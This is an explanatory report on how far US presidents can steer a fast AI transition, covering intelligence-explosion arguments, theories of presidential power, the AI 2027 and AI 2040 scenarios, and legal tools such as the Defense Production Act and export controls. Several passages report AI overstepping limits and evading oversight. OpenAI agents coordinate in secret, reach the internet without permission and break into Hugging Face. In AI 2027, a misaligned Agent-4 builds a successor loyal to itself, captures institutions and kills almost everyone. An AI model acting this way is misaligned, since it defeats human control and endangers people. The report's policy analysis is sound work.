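# Can Political Leaders Steer a Fast AI Transition? Presidential Power and Its Limits

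## What would it mean for a leader to steer a fast AI transition?

Steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberately changing its speed, direction or control. Announcing a policy counts as steering only if development changes as a result. Steering gets harder in a fast AI transition, a period of months or a few years in which AI capabilities change society faster than laws and institutions normally adapt.

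Private companies do most AI development. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. The leading American ones include OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta, and Chinese companies build competing models. A president who wants AI to develop differently therefore has to change what these firms do or can do. Some of their staff would welcome this. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, describes a statement in which about 1,300 employees asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

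### Why a fast transition may be possible

The usual argument for expecting a fast transition relies on an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability grows rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further. Software matters most in the near term because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while producing new chips first requires years of construction.

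The workforce could be very large. OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would match the daily output of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. They also assume that a model as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models, which nobody knows yet.

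Several things could slow the loop. Researchers use up the easy ideas first. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps take a long time, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more. To assess the first problem, economists use r, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of research labour with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, and if nothing else limits progress, progress speeds up while r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In two of them, though, the 90% interval extends below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which would push the estimates up.

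So the case is suggestive, and a leader would have to decide whether to act on it without knowing if it is right. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, although Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Some of the paper's authors work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so they see the evidence firsthand but also have a stake in how governments interpret it.

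If the loop ran long enough, it might produce superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. It might also stall well short of that, or produce systems that are superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before everything else. Either outcome would give governments more time.

### What a leader might try to change

Speed gets the most attention. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic called in June 2026 for the world to have an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A government could also let development continue but cap how far capabilities may rise within a given period, which is one of the measures that Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider.

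Release is a narrower target, concerning who may use a finished model and when. Security is a separate target that covers both theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and the behaviour of the systems themselves. An example of the second problem came in 2026, when OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on hacking tests that they should have completed in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some work of this kind to run on networks with no outside connection.

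Steering also means influencing who controls the systems. Checks between companies, states and branches of government work only while no one party can vastly outthink and outperform the rest, and a party with sole access to a far better AI might be able to. A leader could try to prevent that, or to bring it about, for instance by slowing every developer except a favoured one. Finally, a leader could influence how the gains are shared. Transformer reported that senior officials in the Trump administration had discussed taking government stakes in the large AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of handing over shares voluntarily.

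These aims can conflict. If a government restricts a dangerous model to a short list of approved users, it may improve security while putting a powerful tool in fewer hands. Whether a president steered AI therefore depends on which outcome is being judged.

### Four requirements, and one order

A leader's decision changes an outcome only if four conditions hold. The leader must have the will to act and the authority to give the order, other people must comply, and their compliance must affect the outcome the leader cared about.

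In a hypothetical case, a company tells the White House that in a week it will release a model far better than any earlier one at finding software flaws. The president considers ordering the company to wait 90 days so that banks and power companies can repair their systems first.

The president has to want the delay enough to accept its downsides, and that can't be taken for granted. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a coordinated slowdown, but President Trump refused. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China. CBS News's *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as writing that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Two weeks later Trump announced that he and company leaders had signed an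 accord providing for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A president who rejects one measure can still support another, so the will to impose a 90-day delay has to be assessed separately.

A president who wants to act still needs legal authority. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it binds a private company only if a statute or the Constitution supports it. The order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the order says nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing.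 Writers at Just Security, a law and policy journal, argue that the drafters had little choice, because a compulsory permit would have needed an existing statute or a new one, and the courts would have stopped it at once without plausible statutory backing. The president's lawyers would therefore have to find a law that supports the 90-day delay. They might try the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defense, or export controls, which restrict transfers of technology to foreigners.

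Companies sometimes comply with a government's wishes before it has the legal authority to compel them. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. It added that it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). OpenAI said that going along was the best way to work with the administration towards wider access. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, attributes the compliance to fear. Earlier that month the government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in an episode that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic, and Cato infers that any company refusing the "voluntary" tests can now expect retaliation. Both motives could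 be real. Outsiders cannot easily tell what companies have agreed to, because the administration reportedly finalized its framework in August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

In the invented case, too, the company is only one of the parties that must comply. Officials have to decide which version of the model the order covers and check that nobody outside is using it.

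If everyone obeys the order, the model stays off the market for 90 days, and banks and power companies may or may not use that time to make repairs. A rival may release an equally capable model in the second week. The company can also keep using its model for research, because developers use new systems internally before releasing them and the order covers only release. The order might therefore give a president time for repairs, but it would do almost nothing to slow an intelligence explosion. It can even backfire. RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warned that limits on release and export threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory.

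### How the US Constitution divides the work

The United States divides the power to govern among three branches, and an order like this one involves all three. Annenberg Classroom's *A Decision to Limit Presidential Power* explains that under the first three articles of the Constitution, Congress makes the laws, the president enforces them and federal judges interpret them in particular cases. Congress also sets the agencies' budgets. The president can veto a bill, but Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

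For the delayed model, Congress would write the statute that permits the delay and fund engineers who can test the model. An agency under the president would apply the statute to this company and this release. The company could then sue, and a judge would decide whether the statute allows what the agency did.

The best-known case of that last step came in 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War and President Harry Truman ordered the government to seize the mills. Truman already had a law that allowed him to order the strikers back to work for 80 days, but Congress had passed it over his veto, and he chose seizure instead. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* recounts. Much earlier, in *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Court had held that an act of Congress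 overrides a president's conflicting order.

A treaty with another country needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Presidents often avoid that vote by signing executive agreements, which they can conclude on their own.

### Persuading, acting alone, and the state as one person

Scholars disagree about what presidents can accomplish within this arrangement. Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Truman's White House, wrote *Presidential Power* (1960) partly out of frustration with books that described the office by listing its legal powers. He argued that the Constitution created "separated institutions sharing powers", so a president almost always needs something from people who have their own authority and reasons for acting. Neustadt concluded that "presidential power is the power to persuade." Truman had complained that he spent his days trying to persuade people to do things they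 should have had the sense to do anyway. He expected his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, to say "Do this, do that" and find that nothing happened.

Neustadt did accept that a president can sometimes get something done simply by giving an order. *Richard Neustadt, Presidential Power* (2010), a reader's notes on his book, lists the conditions for this, which include the president's personal involvement, a clear instruction, publicity and recognized authority. Neustadt's examples were Truman's seizure of the steel mills, Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 and Eisenhower's use of troops to desegregate schools in Little Rock in 1957. In each case the president gave the order because gentler methods had failed, and by Neustadt's account none of the three orders achieved the president's larger aim.

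Four decades later, William Howell (2003), in *Power without Persuasion*, objected that this picture misses much of what presidents do. They issued 10,203 executive orders between 1920 and 1998. Many were routine, but others made policy that Congress would not have passed. After efforts in Congress to send young Americans abroad on charitable work had faltered three years running, John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps himself and paid for it out of discretionary funds. Howell argues that presidents can do this because they move first and act alone. An order stands unless a court rules against it or Congress passes a law against it, which usually requires enough votes to survive a veto.

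Howell and Neustadt disagree less than the titles of their books suggest. Howell says his book covers how presidents make policy, not how others carry it out, and that carrying it out depends a good deal on persuasion. Truman ordered the armed forces to desegregate in 1948, but they took decades to do so fully. In terms of the four requirements, Howell mostly explains how a president can give an order and have it stand, while Neustadt explains why people may still not follow it. Howell also notes that the Constitution doesn't give presidents the clear and immediate authority over private parties that they have over federal agencies, which matters a good deal when the order is to OpenAI.

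Even inside the government, a president's legal authority does not guarantee control. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, talking with Jack Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a president who could fire the head of almost any agency at will would still struggle to direct some three million civilian employees. Rozenshtein sees this as more a management problem than a legal one, and thinks AI may eventually ease it.

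A third theory concerns what people mean when they say that a government decided something. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison 1968), later expanded into the book *Essence of Decision* (1971), explains the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 in three ways. The ordinary explanation treats a nation as one rational person, and the analyst looks for the goal that makes its action sensible. The organizational explanation treats the action as the output of large agencies following standard procedures, so what they do depends on what they already know how to do. The bargaining explanation treats it as the result of a contest among officials who share power and want different things. Allison wrote that someone watching a chess game on a screen would assume that one player was moving the pieces. After several games, the observer might suspect a loose alliance whose members each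 moved their own pieces by routine, or a group haggling over every move.

Suppose the government imposes a 30-day delay instead of the 90-day delay. An analyst who thinks of the state as one person will ask what the president hoped to gain from 30 days. Someone with the organizational view might discover that the testing office already had a 30-day procedure and used it. On the bargaining view, 30 days could be a compromise that was nobody's first choice, reached between an official who wanted 90 days and another who wanted none.

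The unitary-actor assumption is that a government acts like one person who decides and whom everyone obeys. Allison thought it a useful shorthand for many purposes, and it keeps a story manageable. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* rely heavily on it, since in both scenarios a few decisions by leaders settle how the AI transition turns out. Allison's alternatives have their own critics. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition that Allison wrote with Philip Zelikow, the historian Barton Bernstein granted the book's influence but argued that it neither explains the missile crisis nor resolves some of the first edition's conceptual problems. If Bernstein is right, it still makes sense to look for routines and bargaining when an order changes as it is carried out, but finding them doesn't prove that they caused the change.

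## What do AI 2027 and AI 2040 assume leaders will do?

The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, wrote both scenarios. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and ends either with human extinction or with a small group in control of superintelligence. *AI 2040: Plan A* followed in July 2026 and describes how the United States and China could avoid both outcomes by delaying superintelligence until 2040. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Because it wrote the scenarios as stories, the project had to decide who makes each choice, what that person knows and whether anyone resists, all of which a policy paper can leave vague.

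### A vote and an order in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict what will happen, one period at a time. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's models (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) take over more and more of its research.

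In *AI 2027*, the US government mostly watches at first. Early in 2027 officials see that advanced AI could be decisive in cyberwarfare, and they begin building closer ties with the AI companies. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author, compares the new relationship to the one between the government and a defense contractor, short of nationalization. In February China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent. By May the president and a few advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 and know far more about AI progress than the rest of the government, but most of their information comes from OpenBrain.

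The story splits in October 2027 over whether to keep using Agent-4, the AI that by then does most of OpenBrain's research. The company's safety staff have found signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend, and someone leaks their memo to the press. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. It settles for an Oversight Committee of government representatives and company leaders, which has to decide what to do about Agent-4. The evidence against the model is worrying but inconclusive, and DeepCent is only about two months behind, so the United States could lose its lead during a long investigation.

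In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and officials come to trust the successor's advice. Leaders are then in charge in name only, because the AIs have captured the political institutions. In mid-2030, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and investigates. OpenBrain confirms that the model is misaligned, shuts it down, and returns to older, more trustworthy systems to build safer ones. To make up for lost time, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the competing projects at the other leading American companies and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from about a fifth to about half. DeepCent doesn't pause in either ending and ends up with a misaligned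 AI of its own, which the American side eventually has to bargain with.

Almost everyone in this story does as they are told. OpenBrain's employees save their chief executive, but the company carries out the committee's vote, and the president's order is enough to end the rivals' projects. The committee then controls superintelligence. *AI 202X*, a later scenario written in response, quotes a passage in which the members ask a model called Safer-3 whether its instructions should serve all humans or only Americans, and whether anyone needs protection from the committee itself. *AI 2027* says that its authors don't endorse many of the actions in this ending and that the ending's technical assumptions are optimistic.

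By the start of 2026, AI Futures Project also doubted that a single company would dominate, so its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. A committee inside one company would control much less of the outcome in that scenario.

### From a forecast to a recommendation

The AI 2027 team found that, on quantitative measures, AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace it had predicted, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a detailed guide to the second scenario (Hamamoto, 2026). By August 2026 the team put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of its prediction.

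*AI 2040* can't be scored in that way because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction", according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. It recommends that governments carry out its plan and predicts what would follow if they did. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Thomas Larsen led the project and had the final say on its content, with Kokotajlo and four others as co-authors.

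Alexander, who helped with the writing but is not listed as an author this time, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America "makes only good choices" in the story. Other countries behave naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they would benefit. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, in August 2026 that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

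He defends the method as "scenario scrutiny". Many plans for AI prove unworkable once someone writes down, step by step, how they would succeed. A group that assumes the United States is willing can still find out whether the rest of its plan works, including whether China could cheat and how fast the economy would change.

### The 2028 election and five plans

Not much happens in Washington during the first year of *AI 2040*. In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that doesn't change the race between companies. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centers under construction cost twice the US military budget. The candidates argue over what to do, but *AI 2040* never reveals who wins because it doesn't matter to the story. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that whoever wins carries out the policy they argued for in the debates.

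The candidates must first decide whether the United States should race through an intelligence explosion and put AIs in charge of more and more things faster than China can. A president who decides against racing looks for a deal with China. One who decides to race, or sees no alternative, must then decide whether to slow down at all and whether to attack China's program. Each of the resulting plans has a letter.

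Plan D, the race, is the default. The president promises light-touch regulation, and the companies automate their own research at nearly full speed while spending at least 1% of their resources on safety. In the scenario's version of Plan D, AI can automate coding in early 2030, and superintelligence arrives a year later.

In Plan C, the leading American company uses part of its lead for safety work. Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at about six months, so the company can slow down by only a few months. The president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. The talks fail because China insists on checking American compliance for itself and the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors. The leading company reluctantly pauses, then resumes after its competitors catch up. In a variant, C+, domestic regulation imposes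 a slowdown of at least two months.

Under Plan B, the United States tries to lengthen its lead by holding China back. The mildest form uses very strict export controls, a stronger one uses cyber sabotage, and the most extreme uses military strikes. The president merges people, computing power and algorithms from the major American companies into a single project under presidential control. By 2031, advisers are pressing the president either to hand control to the AIs or to escalate towards war.

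Plan A, the recommended course, is a slowdown that the United States and China agree on and can each verify. Plan S goes further and shuts down frontier development. In that scenario, a new president seeks a worldwide moratorium and China agrees. People can keep using existing models, but governments ban research into better algorithms. The AI Futures Project said in the discussion after the launch that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". It still prefers Plan A, mainly because it expects a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, before researchers have learned enough to make the next race safer.

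Eli Lifland, a co-author, compared the plans in a supplement, assuming that the government attempts each one starting in early 2029. Hamamoto presents the results. The first three columns of numbers are Lifland's median estimates, and the last is the range across five authors.

| Plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
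|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| B: sabotage China | about 2 years (cyber), 3 years (military) | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| S: shutdown | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | included under "other" |

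Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His co-authors disagree widely about some of the figures. Estimates of the chance that Plan D avoids a takeover range from Kokotajlo's 10% to Ryan Greenblatt's 55%. Before the scenario existed, Greenblatt (2025) labelled plans with a similar set of letters and estimated takeover risks from 7% under a ten-year international slowdown to 75% if almost nobody tried to prevent a takeover.

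### The agreement with China

In 2029 the new president announces that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes international cooperation. China accepts. In the story its leaders already worry about unemployment, unrest and rogue AI, and they also fear what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Alexander adds that China is losing, so an enforced tie would suit it. (A later section considers whether a real Chinese government would agree.)

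The first year's measures are crude because they have to be quick. Major data center owners and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, starting with purchases of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip), which cost about $100 million. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training runs stop, although companies can keep running existing models for customers, and devices installed in the data centers check that no training is taking place. About 1% of chip sales can't be traced at first. Satellite images reveal half of those chips, and the two governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who comes forward about the rest. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power, and most of the world has joined what is now called the Consortium.

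Much of the difference between the two stories results from whether the president lets Chinese inspectors into American data centers. The president who makes this deal does, while the president in Plan C refuses and gets no deal.

Control of new chips depends on the few companies that can design advanced AI chips and the few factories that can make them. In Alexander's account, the two governments "simply tell these companies and factories" to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check. Kokotajlo imagines the agreement as continuous work. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compared it with American and Soviet coordination during the Second World War and pictured hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing, with no single world regulator.

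From 2030 the Consortium follows four principles. The first is to slow progress whenever safety requires it. The second is openness, so companies publish almost all their AI research and training but keep customers' conversations private. This lets companies in other countries catch up, which serves the third principle, spreading power more widely. The fourth is to keep progress reversible. Governments favor bigger data centers over better algorithms because they can switch off or destroy a data center but can't recall a leaked algorithm. New data centers therefore have kill switches that both the United States and China can use. As a cruder safeguard, China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them. Kokotajlo calls this "very dumb" but useful in case anyone has tampered with the switches.

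Training resumes under a ceiling on model capability, which both countries raise together and at the same rate. *AI 2040* also has Consortium members confine AI-enabled industry to monitored zones and let production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely sympathetic review. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, governments stop raising the ceiling. Researchers then spend about five years learning how to make more capable systems trustworthy, with a great deal of help from the existing AIs.

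The last decision comes around 2040, when governments loosen the limits and hand over so much control to AIs that people could no longer shut them all down. Alexander describes presidents keeping day-to-day policy while AIs get the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so the AIs would refuse a leader who tried to launch missiles for no reason. In his account, voters and politicians also make better choices, partly because AI forecasters help them see what each policy would do.

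In the scenario, nothing important happens domestically until China agrees. Kokotajlo has since reconsidered this order, telling Lawfare that serious domestic regulation would probably have to come first and would make a deal more likely. In August 2026 the group proposed some options, including a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

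### The authors' own odds

When the scenario came out, five of its authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3% to 15%, and all five thought Plan D was the most likely path. Rodriguez and Cox give a slightly higher range, 5% to 20%, for Plan A "or something like it". Kokotajlo's own estimate for Plan A rose from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and his estimate for Plan D fell from 30% to 20%. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one author wrote that *AI 2040* would "probably" not come true, regardless of when superintelligence was due, because it depends on the US government deciding to change course. The post itself, published the day after the launch, also names American domestic governance as a part of the plan the group is especially unsure about.

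Once signed, the deal has to last about a decade. According to Friedman's critical essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI 2040 team's analysis gives it roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Lifland has separately estimated the risk at 35% to 40% within five years, with collapse and impairment about equally likely. If the 48% figure is right, the chance that governments adopt Plan A and still have it working ten years later is only about 2% to 8%. Even then, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

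The scenario also assumes that governments make the deal about a year before AI can automate coding. The later they make it, the more dangerous a secret project becomes, because it begins with better AI. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he saw an even chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the president elected that November takes office.

### What each scenario takes for granted

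| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| **Presidential authority** | In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close rival AI projects and move their computing power to OpenBrain. | A newly elected president can commit the country to a training pause, foreign inspections and a decade of shared limits. |
| **Compliance** | OpenBrain carries out the committee's vote and its rivals give up their projects. Employees successfully resist only the removal of their chief executive. | American companies declare their chips, stop training and publish their research. China may try to cheat, so inspectors and monitoring devices have to catch it. |
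| **Capacity** | A few officials supervise OpenBrain, relying on its staff and models for information. | Governments trace about 99% of AI computing power, inspect data centers abroad and judge when each increase in capability is safe. |
| **Time** | Officials become closely involved in early 2027, the committee votes that October, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028 or soon after. | The president acts about a year before AI can automate coding. The first controls take a year, and the agreement then delays superintelligence until 2040. |

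## What legal powers does a president have over AI companies?

No US statute gives the president general authority over AI development. To give an AI company an order, a president has to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as supplying a war, controlling foreign trade or keeping nuclear secrets. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than a dozen of these laws for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, to see whether they could support a full licensing system for advanced chips and for the creation and release of frontier models. They concluded that the laws could not, although several could support parts of such a system.

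### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Title I lets the government give orders to companies, Title III lets it offer them loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII includes a power to demand information. A president can use Title I after deciding that an order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress first limited "national defense" to military and atomic energy work but later added energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, as Mehra (2025) recounts in *Executive Orders on AI*. Critical infrastructure includes vital computer systems, so defending banks and power grids against AI-assisted hacking probably counts as national defense.

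The president needs both a defense purpose and a power that fits the particular order. Title I of the Defense Production Act contains two such powers, which work quite differently. Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes them in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, which Lawfare published after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

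Under a priority order, an AI company would sell the government the same model that other customers use, but serve the government first when computing power is short. Agencies regularly issue these orders, including for software, and existing regulations specify how companies must respond, so a president can use this power quickly and courts are unlikely to object. But priority orders do little to steer AI, because they don't change the model and they slow research only if the government buys so much capacity that the company has little left.

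The other power lets the president make a company accept a contract. It also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks appropriate. The government used the allocation power in the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories, and in the coronavirus pandemic to redirect vaccines and test kits. Presidents have otherwise hardly used it since the 1950s, so nobody knows how broadly courts would let them apply it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president has to find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs in another way would cause real hardship in that market. A shortage of computing power might satisfy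 these requirements, but a finished model is harder to call scarce because its owner can copy it.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the company's contract, which ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted Claude without those restrictions. In Rozenshtein's analysis, the government would argue that it wanted the same model, with the same weights, and that the allocation power covers the conditions of sale. Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service, and that an unrestricted Claude is a product it doesn't sell to anyone.

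The difference matters because the Act doesn't clearly allow the government to demand products that a company doesn't make. Some agencies believe the Act allows this. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, has replied that Congress would have needed to say so plainly. The regulations somewhat support Baker's view, because a company can normally reject an order for "an item not supplied", although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language gives the government a slight advantage in a dispute over terms.

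An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would be harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Government lawyers could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could cite the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI was relying on a general procedural law, whereas the DPA expressly lets the government compel companies. Forced retraining also raises the unsettled free-speech question of whether a company expresses its own values when it decides how to train a model.

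A president might instead want the model itself, including its weights. The 1950 Act contained a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The allocation power might still let a president assign a data center's capacity to someone else. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the transfer of computing power to OpenBrain fits the text of the Act fairly well, but the closure of its rivals' projects does not.

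Title I also doesn't mention stopping an activity because it is dangerous. Allocation can stop an activity, as when a civilian factory that got no copper in 1951 had to stop making whatever needed it, but the government withheld that copper because it needed the metal for weapons. A president who took computing power away from training runs because the resulting models might be unsafe would be using a supply law to regulate safety, and a judge would probably recognize that.

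Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial to a frontier developer, but executives would take the prison term seriously. Rozenshtein expects that a company would obey under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. He also thinks Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behavior.

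### Biden's reporting rule

President Joe Biden had already applied the DPA to AI in a much milder way. His executive order of October 2023 required companies developing powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department said it had begun collecting this information by the end of January 2024, about three months after the order. The order relied mainly on Title VII, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act or study an industry.

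Mehra, writing for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that Biden overreached. Mehra says Congress wanted the Act to ensure a supply of essential goods in a crisis, and information gathering has to serve that purpose. But Biden's rule addressed harms that AI might cause in the future. Mehra objects on the same grounds to other uses of the Act, including Trump's order keeping meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and Biden's effort to speed up production of baby formula.

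Bullock and colleagues found the public arguments against the rule legally dubious. The Commerce Department had long used the power to survey industries that matter to defense, including the AI sector in 1994. Continuous reporting on every large model goes further than an occasional survey, so Mehra has a point about past practice, even if the wording of the Act supports Biden's rule. No court settled the question. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In any case, the power only lets the government collect information. A president could use it to learn that a company was training a dangerous model, but would need another law to act on that information.

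### Did Congress renew the Act?

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to imitate some of its provisions. It lapsed again in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

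Congress kept the Act from lapsing that September by including an extension to December 11, 2026 in a stopgap spending bill. Trump signed the bill on September 2, after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In October the administration announced that it would spend DPA money to increase refinery output, according to CBS News's *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

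Unless Congress extends it again, most of the Act expires on December 11. A pending bill, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would extend the Act until September 2031 but limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president could probably meet that condition by declaring an emergency over AI, though the declaration would be public.

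A few provisions do not expire. One lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and protects the participants from antitrust law. If frontier developers wanted to slow down together, and the government could present the slowdown as serving national defense, this provision might be more useful to a president than any power to compel them.

### Export controls

Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a license to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad, even when there is no emergency. It can do this by publishing a rule or by writing to a single company. In August 2022, it told Nvidia by letter that sales of its most advanced AI chips to China required a license, effective immediately. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge regulations in court, although a company can still argue that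 an order violates the Constitution.

Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so export controls can apply to the many foreign researchers at American AI companies. A company that offers its model over the internet can't easily tell which users are foreign. If the government forbids it to serve foreigners, it may have to withdraw the model from everyone until it can check. That makes export controls the closest thing a president has to a quick way to block a model's release, and the government used them against Anthropic in June 2026.

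Export controls don't cover an American company that trains a model in the United States, lets only American staff work with it and sells it only to Americans, because the company exports nothing. The rules also generally exclude software and technology that a developer has already published, so they do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

### IEEPA after the tariff ruling

The 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president broad control over dealings with foreigners. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president's powers then include investigating, blocking, regulating, compelling and prohibiting transactions, but only those involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An order can take effect the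 day the president signs it. Biden used the law in 2023 to begin restricting American investment in Chinese AI.

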